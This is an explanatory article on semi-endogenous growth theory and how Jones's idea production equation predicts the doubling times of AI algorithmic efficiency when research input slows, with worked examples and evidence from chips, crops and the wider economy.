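# Semi-endogenous growth theory and the pace of AI progress when research input slows

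## Why steady progress may need growing effort

Semi-endogenous growth theory holds that technology improves at a steady rate only if the amount of research keeps growing, because each further proportional gain tends to be harder to find than the one before. The economist Charles Jones set out the theory in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Growth in his model is "endogenous" because it comes from research that people in the economy decide to do. It is only "semi-endogenous" because its long-run pace depends on factors that economists usually take as given, such as the growth of the population that supplies the researchers.

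Economists now apply the theory to artificial intelligence (AI). Research staff and compute (computation and the machines that provide it) have both grown quickly during AI's recent advance, and neither can keep growing that fast forever. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start their account of AI progress from Jones's model. They note that power supply, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually constrain the growth of compute.

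### The puzzle of 1995

Jones was answering a model that Paul Romer had published in 1990. Romer began with a difference between ideas and ordinary goods. Only one factory at a time can use a given lathe, but any number can use the same chip design. Researchers produce new ideas, and they can all draw on everything found so far. In Romer's model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the amount of skilled labour in research. He held the total supply of skilled labour fixed for simplicity, which gave a constant growth rate. But real workforces grow, and in the model doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate.

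*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) compared that implication with the historical record. The number of scientists and engineers working in research and development in the United States rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the end of the 1980s. In Japan, it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. On Romer's assumption, an economy that grew at 2 per cent a year in 1950 and then increased its number of researchers fivefold should have ended up growing at 10 per cent a year.

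Growth in American income per person did not speed up. It averaged 1.81 per cent a year between 1880 and 1929 and 1.75 per cent a year between 1929 and 1987. Jones noted that an economist in 1929 who projected the trend of the previous half-century forward to 1987 would have overestimated income per person by only about 5 per cent. He also looked at total factor productivity, the part of output that extra machines and labour cannot account for. Its growth had no distinct trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan.

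Jones acknowledged that growth figures are noisy. His 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in average American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 ran from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. That range allows for a sizeable speed-up, but even the top of it would only about double the growth rate. Ideas also cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit. Pooling France, Germany, Japan and the United States does not help Romer's assumption, though, because the number of researchers was rising in all four. Larger populations do not fully explain the rise, since Jones (2002) found that the share of American workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of 1 per cent.

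Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He wrote that only evidence could settle whether research opportunities were petering out, and he knew of no recent history to suggest that they were. Jones's figures later provided some evidence that they were.

Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* explains the same postwar record differently. In models of this type, a bigger economy has more kinds of product, and the extra researchers spread out across them. Each product then gets about as much research as before and improves at about the same pace, so Romer's assumption can still hold for each product. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, replies that studies of individual technologies count against this too, because research effort has had to rise there as well. His best-known example is Moore's law, the regular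 doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. By the end of the period he examined, that doubling took 18 times the research effort it had in the early 1970s.

### Standing on shoulders and fishing out

Past discoveries affect new research in two opposite ways. One, called "standing on shoulders", is that they make researchers more productive. Romer's example is a pair of engineers with the same years of schooling, one working today and the other a century ago. Today's engineer gets more done because he or she can use the solutions to design problems from the past hundred years.

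The opposite effect is called fishing out. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish. Each catch leaves fewer fish, so the next one takes longer to catch. Researchers may likewise find the most obvious ideas first.

A fixed number of researchers may not sustain steady growth, even if past discoveries help new research more than they use up the easy ideas, because growth is measured relative to the existing stock of techniques. Suppose a field has 100 techniques and ten researchers add ten more in a year, so the stock grows by 10 per cent. When the field has 200 techniques, ten discoveries a year add only 5 per cent, and keeping up 10 per cent growth takes 20. The field then needs more researchers unless the larger stock has made each one twice as productive.

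Romer assumed that researchers' productivity rises in proportion to the stock of ideas. Jones allowed it to rise more slowly, in which case growth slows unless the number of researchers increases, even if each becomes more productive every year. He represented the net result of the two effects with a single parameter, φ (phi), which has to be estimated from data. For any φ below the value Romer assumed, a one-off increase in research, say from a subsidy, speeds up growth for a time and leaves technology at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached, but the growth rate eventually returns to where it was.

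### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the proportional change in a quantity per unit of time. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double if it keeps growing at that rate:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate ≈ 70 ÷ (growth rate in per cent)

Jones uses an approximation, the "rule of 70", to convert Moore's law, a doubling every two years, into growth of 35 per cent a year. That rate is continuously compounded, so the increase over a full year is about 41 per cent.

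Exponential growth means a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every year reaches 200, 400 and 800 after one, two and three years. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, it makes a straight line. Logarithmic growth is much slower. The quantity gains a fixed amount each time the elapsed time doubles, so it might be 100 in year 1, 200 in year 2, 300 in year 4 and 400 in year 8. The first doubling takes one year, the second takes six, and the third, from 400 to 800, takes 120.

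A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 100 every year takes one year to double, then two years to double again, then four. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step up, this straight-line growth flattens into a curve that looks like logarithmic growth. A technology can therefore improve without limit while its doubling time keeps getting longer.

### What goes into AI research, and what comes out

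Research input is the effort that goes into finding improvements. In AI, part of it is the work of staff, who think up ideas, write the code and interpret the results. Another part is experimental compute, the computation they use to try ideas out. AI systems increasingly do some of the work too, and running them also takes compute. Training compute, the computation that goes into producing a released model, is separate because it makes the model more capable directly, even without new ideas.

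The output of the research is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, is a small-scale example. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two, through 82 improvements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that human contributors worked roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The estimate is very uncertain, but two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

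To measure progress over a longer period, Cunningham and colleagues use the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. By 2026 that requirement had shrunk 700-fold, equivalent to about nine and a half doublings of efficiency in seven years, or one every nine months. They add that a full accounting would also cover abilities beyond text prediction and allow for methods that help more at some scales than at others.

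Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A shortage of chips or electricity can therefore slow AI progress in two ways. The next model gets less training compute than it would otherwise have had, and researchers can run fewer experiments to improve algorithmic efficiency.

Budgets and headcounts are poor measures of research input when AI systems do some of the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises an investigation that METR carried out inside the AI company Anthropic and published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out faster growth of compute as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its research. Outsiders cannot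 check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If METR's findings are even roughly right, research input can keep growing for a while after hiring and chip purchases level off.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a laboratory needs to reach a known standard. Researchers mostly use two other measures to track how much the best models have improved.

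The first, METR's time horizon, is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The tasks are also self-contained pieces of software work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts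 in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI data in which the horizon on real research tasks is far shorter and has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It covers more than software. Unlike a time horizon, which is a length of time and can double, the ECI is a scale on which only differences are meaningful, so progress on it has to be stated in points per year.

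### Three ways for input to slow

People who say that AI's inputs will "stop accelerating" can mean different things. Input may keep growing by a constant percentage each year, but a smaller one than before. This growth is still exponential, so the amount added each year keeps rising and input is still accelerating. Or input may grow by a constant amount each year, as when an industry opens the same number of new data centres every year. Or it may stay flat, with the same staff running the same number of experiments every year.

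The table shows each kind of slowdown for a hypothetical laboratory whose research input used to double every year and has now reached 100 units.

| Years since the slowdown | Input grows 25 per cent a year | Input grows by 25 units a year | Input stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 100 |
| 4 | 244 | 200 | 100 |
| 8 | 596 | 300 | 100 |
| 16 | 3,553 | 500 | 100 |

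Research input that grows by 25 per cent a year doubles roughly every three years for as long as the growth lasts. If input instead starts at 100 units and grows by 25 units a year, its growth rate starts at 25 per cent, falls to 12.5 per cent after four years and 5 per cent after 16, and keeps falling. From the same starting point, the two paths are equal after one year, but after 16 years they differ by a factor of seven. Flat input has a growth rate of zero from the start, even though researchers are still making discoveries.

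The important question for AI is whether, on each of these paths, the doubling times of algorithmic efficiency, effective compute and the time horizon would settle at a longer value or keep lengthening, and how soon anyone would notice. If Romer's assumption held for AI, a laboratory with flat research input would keep doubling its algorithmic efficiency at the pace it had reached when the input levelled off. If Jones is right, each doubling would take longer than the last, by an amount that depends on how quickly ideas in AI get harder to find.

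## Theory: what Jones's equation predicts when input slows

Jones's theory rests on an equation for the flow of new ideas:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ

A is the stock of ideas, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it grows per unit of time. R is research input, and θ (theta) is a constant that converts units of input into units of ideas.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the flow of ideas rises when research input rises at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. Jones suggests that λ may be lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's discoveries. At λ = 0.5, doubling research input raises the flow by only 41 per cent. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also allows for values above 1, where researchers complement each other.

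The exponent φ plays the same role for past ideas. If A doubles while research input stays the same, the flow of new ideas changes by a factor of 2^φ. The growth rate of A is this flow divided by A, which has doubled, so the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(φ−1). The table shows both effects for a fixed research input, along with β (beta), which is 1 − φ.

| φ | β | Flow of new ideas after A doubles | Growth rate of A after A doubles |
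|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | a quarter of what it was | an eighth of what it was |
| 0 | 1 | unchanged | half of what it was |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 times as large | 0.71 times as large |
| 1 | 0 | twice as large | unchanged |
| 2 | −1 | four times as large | twice as large |

### The cases of φ

When φ is below 0, fishing out outweighs standing on shoulders, so a team of constant size adds less to the stock of ideas each year than the year before. At φ = 0 the two effects cancel, and the team adds the same amount every year.

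When φ is between 0 and 1, past ideas help on balance, so a team of fixed size adds more ideas every year. But its additions grow more slowly than the stock of ideas. Proportional improvements therefore get harder to find whenever φ is below 1.

For AI, β is often the more convenient number because researchers usually report gains as percentages, such as a 10 per cent cut in training compute. Jones points to a family of growth models that treat technology as a ladder, with each rung a fixed percentage above the one below. A positive β means each rung takes more work than the last.

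Romer assumes φ = 1, so the growth rate doesn't depend on the stock of ideas. Jones objects that constant research input produces steady growth only if φ is exactly 1. Growth eventually fades at any lower value and speeds up without limit at any higher one. He adds that every model of steady exponential growth needs some quantity that grows in proportion to itself. In Romer's model that quantity is ideas, while Jones uses population, because people have children roughly in proportion to their number. For AI, the quantity would have to be spending on staff and compute, which can outgrow the economy only until its share of the economy stops rising.

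The objection has less force over short periods, because Romer's assumption can be slightly wrong and still describe a decade of progress well. Suppose φ is 0.99 and a laboratory with constant research input doubles its algorithmic efficiency in a year. Ten years later, its doubling time would be only about 1.07 years.

When φ is above 1, past progress speeds up research so much that even a constant number of researchers produces ever faster growth. Trammell and Korinek work through the case of φ = 2. If the first doubling of technology takes one period, the next takes half a period and the one after that a quarter, so the equation gives infinite technology by the end of the second period. Like Jones, they infer from the historical record that φ has been below 1.

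### How growth finds its level

Dividing both sides of Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A depends on the amount of research input, not on how fast that input is rising. When a laboratory starts to expand more slowly, it still has the staff and chips it had the day before, so the growth rate falls gradually rather than at once. It falls because ideas keep getting harder to find and input no longer rises fast enough to compensate.

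A sudden halving of input R immediately divides the growth rate g by 2^λ. If input then resumes its old rate of growth, g gradually returns to its old value, but A stays below the path it would otherwise have followed. For a laboratory on a steady path whose input doubles every year, the halving eventually delays A by one year, because input reaches each level a year later than it would have.

To see how the growth rate changes over time, take logarithms of the equation for g and differentiate:

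dg/dt = g · (λ·g_R − β·g)

Here g_R is the growth rate of research input. The term λ·g_R is the boost from extra research, and β·g is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress creates more drag because it uses up the easier ideas sooner. As long as β is positive and input keeps growing at a constant rate, g moves towards the point where the two terms cancel:

g = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

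This is the balanced growth path, and r is the returns to research. If r is 2, research input that grows by 10 per cent a year eventually produces 20 per cent annual growth in A. Trammell and Korinek note that the path is stable. If A gets ahead of it, the remaining ideas are harder to find and growth slows. If A falls behind, growth speeds up. In Romer's case β is zero, so nothing offsets the boost from growing input and there is no such path.

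The returns to research, r, also determine how much R has to rise to keep g constant while A doubles. The required factor is 2^(1/r), so R has to quadruple if r is 0.5, double if r is 1 and rise by 41 per cent if r is 2.

The same result is easier to apply to AI when it is written in terms of the doubling time, D = ln 2 ÷ g:

dD/dt = β·ln 2 − λ·g_R·D

The first term lengthens the doubling time, D, by the same amount every year, and growing input counteracts it. D is the time a doubling would take at the current growth rate, so if growth is slowing, the next doubling takes longer than D.

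### Slower exponential growth

If the growth rate of research input falls from one constant value to a lower one, the doubling time of A lengthens until it settles at ln 2 ÷ (r·g_R), where g_R is the new rate. If A was on its balanced growth path before the slowdown, the same formula with the old rate gives the old doubling time, so the ratio of the new doubling time to the old does not depend on r. Halving the growth rate of research input, for example, eventually doubles the doubling time.

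Jones applies this to researchers in the United States. Their number grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 per cent a year from 2003 to 2018, which is 38 per cent slower. If the lower rate is permanent, the theory implies that long-run growth will also be 38 per cent lower, so doubling would take about 1.6 times as long.

Growth rates in these formulas are continuously compounded, which matters when input grows as fast as it has in AI. Input that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. Halving that rate to 0.55 means input grows 1.73-fold each year. Slowing from a threefold to a 1.5-fold annual increase cuts the growth rate by more than half and makes the eventual doubling time 2.7 times as long.

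The result can fail if A is not on its balanced path when input growth halves. If a laboratory doubles the growth rate of its input, then returns it to its former rate before the growth of A has responded, A keeps growing at the same rate as before. If input growth had already slowed and A was still adjusting, a further halving would eventually make A's doubling time more than twice as long as it was at the time of the cut.

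When input grows at a constant rate, the equation allows steady growth only at r·g_R, so a constant doubling time is a sign that growth is balanced, but not that it can last. Jones attributes about 80 per cent of postwar American growth to rising education and a rising share of workers in research. Neither can rise forever, yet together they kept growth fairly stable for decades. AI laboratories could likewise have a steady doubling time for years while their spending took up a growing share of investment.

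The adjustment has a half-life, the time it takes to close half of the remaining gap between the current and final doubling times:

half-life = ln 2 ÷ (λ·g_R)

If λ is 1, the half-life is about 0.6 years when input triples every year and 1.7 years when it grows 50% a year. If λ is 0.5, both half-lives double. Progress also adjusts more slowly to a more severe slowdown, because the half-life depends on the new growth rate of input.

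For the doubling time, this half-life is exact at every stage. For the growth rate, it holds only near the end of the adjustment. Jones gives the exact time for the growth rate to move halfway from its initial value, g0, to its final value, g*:

time = ln((g0 + g*) ÷ g0) ÷ (λ·g_R)

If the growth rate eventually has to halve, it gets halfway to its new level after a time of 0.41 ÷ (λ·g_R). The doubling time takes longer to get halfway to its own new level, although both measures describe the same path.

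Jones's half-lives for the wider economy are far longer. He considers growth in A that starts at 2 per cent a year and eventually falls to 1 per cent. Half of that fall takes 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2. The times are long because he fixes the final growth rate at 1 per cent, which requires λ·g_R of only 0.2 per cent a year when β is 0.2. With λ = 1, research input that grows 1.5-fold a year is growing about 200 times as fast, so AI would adjust in years rather than centuries.

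### Flat input

If research input stops growing, g_R is zero and nothing offsets the lengthening of the doubling time. It increases by β·ln 2 years every year and never settles. The growth rate and the stock of ideas follow:

g(t) = g0 ÷ (1 + β·g0·t)

A(t) = A0 · (1 + β·g0·t)^(1/β)

A0 and g0 are the values of A and g when input levels off. The second formula is a power law, so A eventually grows in proportion to a fixed power of time instead of exponentially. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before it, which is 15 per cent longer if β is 0.2, twice as long if β is 1 and eight times as long if β is 3.

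These differences become large within a decade. Suppose a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency is doubling every year when its research input levels off. Over the next ten years, efficiency would rise 1,024-fold in Romer's case, about 77-fold if β is 0.2, eightfold if β is 1, and not quite threefold if β is 3.

Economists have disagreed about how bleak this case is. Alwyn Young wrote that without strong enough help from past ideas, "the development of the economy grinds to a halt". Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, reply that the growth rate can approach zero while technology still improves without limit. They are right about the equation on this point. With constant research input, A rises faster than linearly if φ is between 0 and 1, linearly if φ is 0, and more slowly than linearly if φ is negative. Complete stagnation would require an infinite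 β.

Research input may not stay flat, however, because it depends on continued funding. Groth and colleagues also work out what a planner would do in an economy with a constant population and φ below 1. If the planner gives future consumption less weight than present consumption, the planner eventually moves all workers from research into production, and growth stops. A laboratory's funders might similarly cut research once each doubling takes long enough.

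Jones shows that if research input shrinks steadily, A approaches a finite limit, even under Romer's assumption. Suppose efficiency is doubling every year when input starts to shrink at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, with λ equal to 1. Efficiency could then rise at most about eightfold if β is 1, or 1,024-fold in Romer's case. Jones uses the same result to study a world with a declining population.

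### Input that grows by a constant amount

Input that rises by the same amount every year can be analysed using Jones's general solution, which works for any history of research:

A(t)^β = A0^β + β · θ · (the total of R^λ from time 0 to t)

The total in brackets is all the research done so far, adjusted for duplication. Two laboratories that start with the same A and reach the same total end up with the same efficiency, whether they did most of the work early or late.

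When input grows by a constant amount each year, R eventually rises in proportion to t, and the total of R^λ over time rises in proportion to t^(1+λ). A therefore tends towards a power law with exponent (1+λ)/β, compared with 1/β for flat input. Its growth rate approaches (1+λ) ÷ (β·t), and its doubling time eventually lengthens by β·ln 2 ÷ (1+λ) years each year. So if an industry opens the same number of data centres every year, doubling times still lengthen, but more slowly than with flat input. They lengthen half as fast if λ is 1, and two thirds as fast if λ is 0.5.

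The next table applies all three slowdowns to a laboratory whose research input and algorithmic efficiency both used to double every year. For illustration, λ and β are both 1, and input starts at 100 units. The figures are current doubling times for algorithmic efficiency, in years.

| Years since the slowdown | Input grows 25 per cent a year | Input grows by 25 units a year | Input stays flat |
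|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 12.1 |

With 25 per cent annual growth, the doubling time levels off at 3.1 years, while in the other two columns it keeps rising. The first two columns are indistinguishable after one year and still close after four, so it would be hard to tell from early data whether the doubling time would level off.

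Groth and colleagues faced a similar problem with national economies. The power-law curve fit postwar income per person very well in their sample of rich countries. But economies settling down to slower exponential growth could produce similar data, so Groth and colleagues did not conclude that these countries were on a power-law path.

### What r leaves out

Two fields with the same returns to research can respond to a slowdown in input at very different speeds. In the table, λ and β are both 1, so r is 1. If both were 0.4, r would still be 1, and 25 per cent annual growth in input would still eventually lead to a doubling time of 3.1 years. But after four years the doubling time would be only 1.6 years, instead of 2.2. With flat input, it would be 2.1 years at that point, instead of 3.8.

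If input growth halves on a balanced path, the doubling time at first lengthens by (β·ln 2)/2 years each year. That is about four months a year if β is 1, and 25 days a year if β is 0.2. With noisy measurements of algorithmic efficiency, a change of 25 days a year could easily go unnoticed for several years.

If A was on a balanced path, the old doubling time and the two growth rates of input are enough to predict where the doubling time will settle after input slows to a new exponential rate. Predicting how quickly it gets there also requires λ. If input is flat, the current doubling time and β are enough to predict later doubling times, because λ matters only when input changes.

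Effective compute responds faster than algorithmic efficiency because its growth rate is the growth rate of training compute plus g, and a slowdown in training compute takes effect immediately. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each double every year, so that effective compute doubles every six months. If training compute and research input stop growing, the doubling time of effective compute immediately rises to a year, then lengthens as algorithmic progress slows.

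### If the assumptions fail

Jones's equation treats A as a single stock of ideas with one φ. Jones notes that the difficulty of finding ideas may vary between industries. It may also vary between parts of AI research, such as model design and the choice of training data. When ideas in one area become harder to find, researchers can move to another. A new approach could also make all researchers more productive at once, which would appear in the equation as a jump in θ. Like a one-off increase in research, this would speed up growth only temporarily. A φ estimated over a period with several such jumps may be higher than the φ within any one approach.

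The equation also sets no upper limit on algorithmic efficiency. Training a model to a given capability may require some minimum amount of compute, whatever the method. If so, algorithmic efficiency for that capability has a maximum. Further gains would become harder as researchers approached it, and the doubling time would lengthen even if research input kept growing exponentially.

Jones's equation also assumes that old ideas keep their value. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) study a model in which part of the stock of knowledge becomes obsolete each period. If existing knowledge helps new research on balance, and the returns to capital and knowledge diminish fast enough, the economy always converges to balanced growth. If existing knowledge hinders new research strongly enough, the economy can alternate between periods of high and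 low innovation. When the stock gets too large, new discoveries become too rare to replace the knowledge going out of date. The stock then shrinks, which makes discoveries easier, and it grows too large again. Le Van and colleagues describe the parameter values behind their most complex cycles as a theoretical stress test rather than an estimate of any real economy. The result is a reason not to assume smooth convergence if φ is very negative, but it is weak evidence that AI progress would move in cycles.

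The path of research input is also taken as given in the three slowdowns, but R depends on A if better AI systems do more of the research.

Research may become more productive for reasons outside the equation, such as discoveries in other fields. If this makes θ grow at a constant rate m, the balanced growth rate becomes (λ·g_R + m) ÷ β. Halving the growth rate of research input then less than doubles the eventual doubling time. If λ·g_R and m had been equal, the doubling time would eventually lengthen by a third. With flat research input, the doubling time would settle at a constant value instead of lengthening forever.

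Finally, φ may drift as a field matures. The equation for the doubling time still holds at each moment with the current value of β, but the eventual doubling time changes. If φ falls from 0.5 to 0, β doubles from 0.5 to 1. The eventual doubling time then doubles even if research input never slows, just as it would if input growth had halved. If φ rises towards 1 while input is flat, the doubling time lengthens more and more slowly, and if φ passes 1 it starts to shorten. It therefore takes a separate measure of research input, as well as a record of algorithmic efficiency, to tell whether progress slowed because research input slowed or because ideas became harder to find at a faster rate.

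## Evidence from economies and industries

Economists test whether ideas get harder to find by comparing how fast a technology improves with how much research goes into improving it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues made this comparison for the American economy and for a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity, the growth rate of A divided by research input, was falling sharply. In a follow-up study mentioned on the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and found similar results.

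Their null hypothesis was Romer's assumption that β is zero, under which a field that keeps adding researchers should improve ever faster.

### Measuring research effort

Research spending grows faster than research effort because researchers' pay rises over time. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by researchers' wages, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a company's annual spending rises from $10 million to $40 million while the cost of a researcher rises from $50,000 to $100,000, its spending quadruples but its effective number of researchers only doubles, from 200 to 400.

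In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn that this correction may be too small. They cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the last researcher to join a field may be less productive than the average one. If so, true research input has grown more slowly than the effective number of researchers, and estimates of β are too high.

Economists also have to match each technology with the research behind it. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but that price fell because of research on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things, and they did not know how to measure all of it. They reported the cases they were most confident in, so their sample leaves out technologies that draw on many fields at once. AI would be hard to match for the same reason, since its progress depends on research into chips and programming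 tools as well as the work of AI laboratories.

### The American economy since the 1930s

For the economy as a whole, A is total factor productivity. The effective number of researchers has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been stable or declining. Jones calculates that these figures are roughly consistent with a β of 3 if λ is 1.

A β of 3 means that r is about a third and φ about −2, so fishing out outweighs standing on shoulders.

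The estimate depends on setting λ to 1. When growth is steady, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.5 would fit just as well, but growth would adjust more slowly. In Jones's example of growth that falls from 2 to 1 per cent a year, half the fall would take 27 years instead of 14.

Some evidence supports the slower version. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira, which combine the results of many earlier studies. One found that a larger stock of ideas reduces the returns to research only weakly. The other found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding more research at a given time, which suggests a λ well below 1. But studies in this field often count patents instead of measuring productivity, so their estimates of β are not directly comparable with Jones's.

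### Computer chips, worked by hand

The equation for the growth rate, applied to the start and end of a period, gives a simple way to calculate β:

β = (λ × doublings of research input + halvings of the growth rate) ÷ doublings of A

It assumes that θ, the constant that converts research into ideas, did not change.

Computer chips are the easiest case because their growth rate hardly changed. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law, at companies such as Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments, amounts to 4.2 doublings. If that rise took 42 years, transistor density doubled 21 times over the same period. Assuming that λ is 1 and the growth rate was constant, β is 4.2 ÷ 21, or 0.2, and r is 5. Counting 50 years instead gives a β of 0.17, so the exact dates make little difference.

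If β had been zero and λ had been 1, an 18-fold rise in research would have made density grow 18 times as fast, doubling about every 40 days by the end. Duplication among researchers could explain only part of the difference, because even at a λ of 0.5, growth would have become more than four times as fast. Growth could have stayed steady with a β of zero only if λ were also zero, in which case research would have no effect.

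### Crops, medicine and firms

Bloom and colleagues also studied yields of corn, cotton, soybeans and wheat; deaths from cancer and heart disease; and the accounts of individual companies. Jones reports that β was positive in essentially every case. It ranged from 0.2 for chips to about 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and averaged about 3. Pharmaceutical research has also become less productive.

The next table shows what these estimates imply if λ is 1. The last column gives the increase in research input needed to keep the growth rate constant while A doubles.

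| Measure of A | β | r | Research input needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times as much |
| Productivity of the American economy | 3 | 0.33 | 8 times as much |
| Yields of corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 64 to 128 times as much |

For a crop with a β of 7, research would have to roughly double each time yields rose by 10 per cent, just to keep them rising at the same rate.

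### Why the β for chips is so low

Research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 7 per cent a year, even though the table makes chip research look far easier to sustain than research in the rest of the economy. Chip research rose 18-fold over 42 years, or about 7 per cent a year, while the growth rate of chip density stayed constant.

The chip industry's β is low because the table shows difficulty per doubling of A, and chip density doubled very often. When density grew by 35 per cent in a year, the research needed to sustain that rate rose by about 7 per cent, which gives a β of 7/35, or 0.2. A crop with a β of 7 whose yield grew by 1 per cent a year would also need 7 per cent more research each year. Its research productivity would fall as fast as the chip industry's, although its β is 35 times as high.

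Jones estimates that ideas grow by about 1 per cent a year across the whole economy. With a β of 3, research has to grow by 3 per cent a year to maintain that rate. Comparing the economy with chips on a per-year basis gives quite a different picture, as the next table shows, again with λ set to 1.

| | American economy | Computer chips |
|---|---|---|
| β | 3 | 0.2 |
| Growth of A per year | 1 per cent | 35 per cent |
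| Growth of research needed for steady progress | 3 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Doubling time of A | 69 years | 2 years |
| Doubling time after ten years of flat research | 90 years | 3.4 years |
| Increase in the doubling time | 30 per cent | 70 per cent |

If research stopped growing in both, chip progress would slow more in proportion, despite chips' much lower β, because it depends on rapidly growing research.

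### How β depends on the unit of output

Engineers can measure progress in chips by transistor density or by how finely a manufacturer can make each part. Halving the width of every part fits about four times as many transistors into the same area, so density rises with the square of fineness. If density doubles every two years, fineness doubles every four. The same research produced both improvements, but β is 0.2 when A is density and 0.4 when A is fineness.

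The general rule follows from the growth equation. Replace A with B = A^k, where k is any positive number. B grows k times as fast as A, so

(1/B) · dB/dt = k · θ · B^(−β/k) · R^λ

The new β is the old one divided by k, and λ does not change, so r is multiplied by k. In the example, k is one half, so r falls from 5 to 2.5. If k were one fifteenth, chips would have the same β as the economy, 3, and would be growing at about 2.3 per cent a year.

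The same problem arises with productivity. Jones measures it as an increase in the effective amount of labour, while others measure it as the increase in output from the same capital and labour. If capital earns a third of income, the second measure grows only two thirds as fast as the first, so a β of 3 becomes 4.5. Two economists who agree on the facts could therefore publish different values of β and r.

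Some results are the same in every unit. If β is positive in one unit, it is positive in all of them. The drag from ideas getting harder to find, which is β times the growth rate, also stays the same, because a change of unit raises one by the same factor that it lowers the other. A slowdown in research lengthens the doubling time by the same percentage in any unit, and the lengthening takes the same amount of time.

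Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, raises a more basic objection. It accepts that ideas are getting harder to find when economists compare the amount of research with proportional gains, but questions that benchmark. The choice matters a great deal for chips, whose density rose about two million-fold in 21 doublings while research rose 18-fold. In absolute terms, chip researchers became far more productive, with each adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year at the end of the period as at the start.

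Proportional gains are still the right benchmark for a question about doubling times, because a doubling is a proportional gain. The objection is also weaker for the economy as a whole, because a φ of −2 means that even absolute gains in productivity have become harder to achieve.

For some measures of progress, it isn't obvious what counts as a proportional gain. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that eventually grows exponentially when research input does. Depending on the field, that may be the original figure, its logarithm or its exponential. This test would rule out using the number of times chip density has doubled as A, because that number rose by only half a unit a year while research input grew exponentially.

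However, their test cannot determine k, because if A grows exponentially, so does every positive power of A. This is a particular problem for a score such as the ECI, on which only differences are meaningful. To use it in the growth equation, a researcher could raise either 2 or 4 to the power of the score. Both would grow exponentially if the score rose steadily, but using 2 would give a β twice as high.

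### Taking β from the economy to AI

Nobody has established a value of k that converts the economy's productivity into algorithmic efficiency, so there is no reason to expect the economy's β of 3 to apply to AI.

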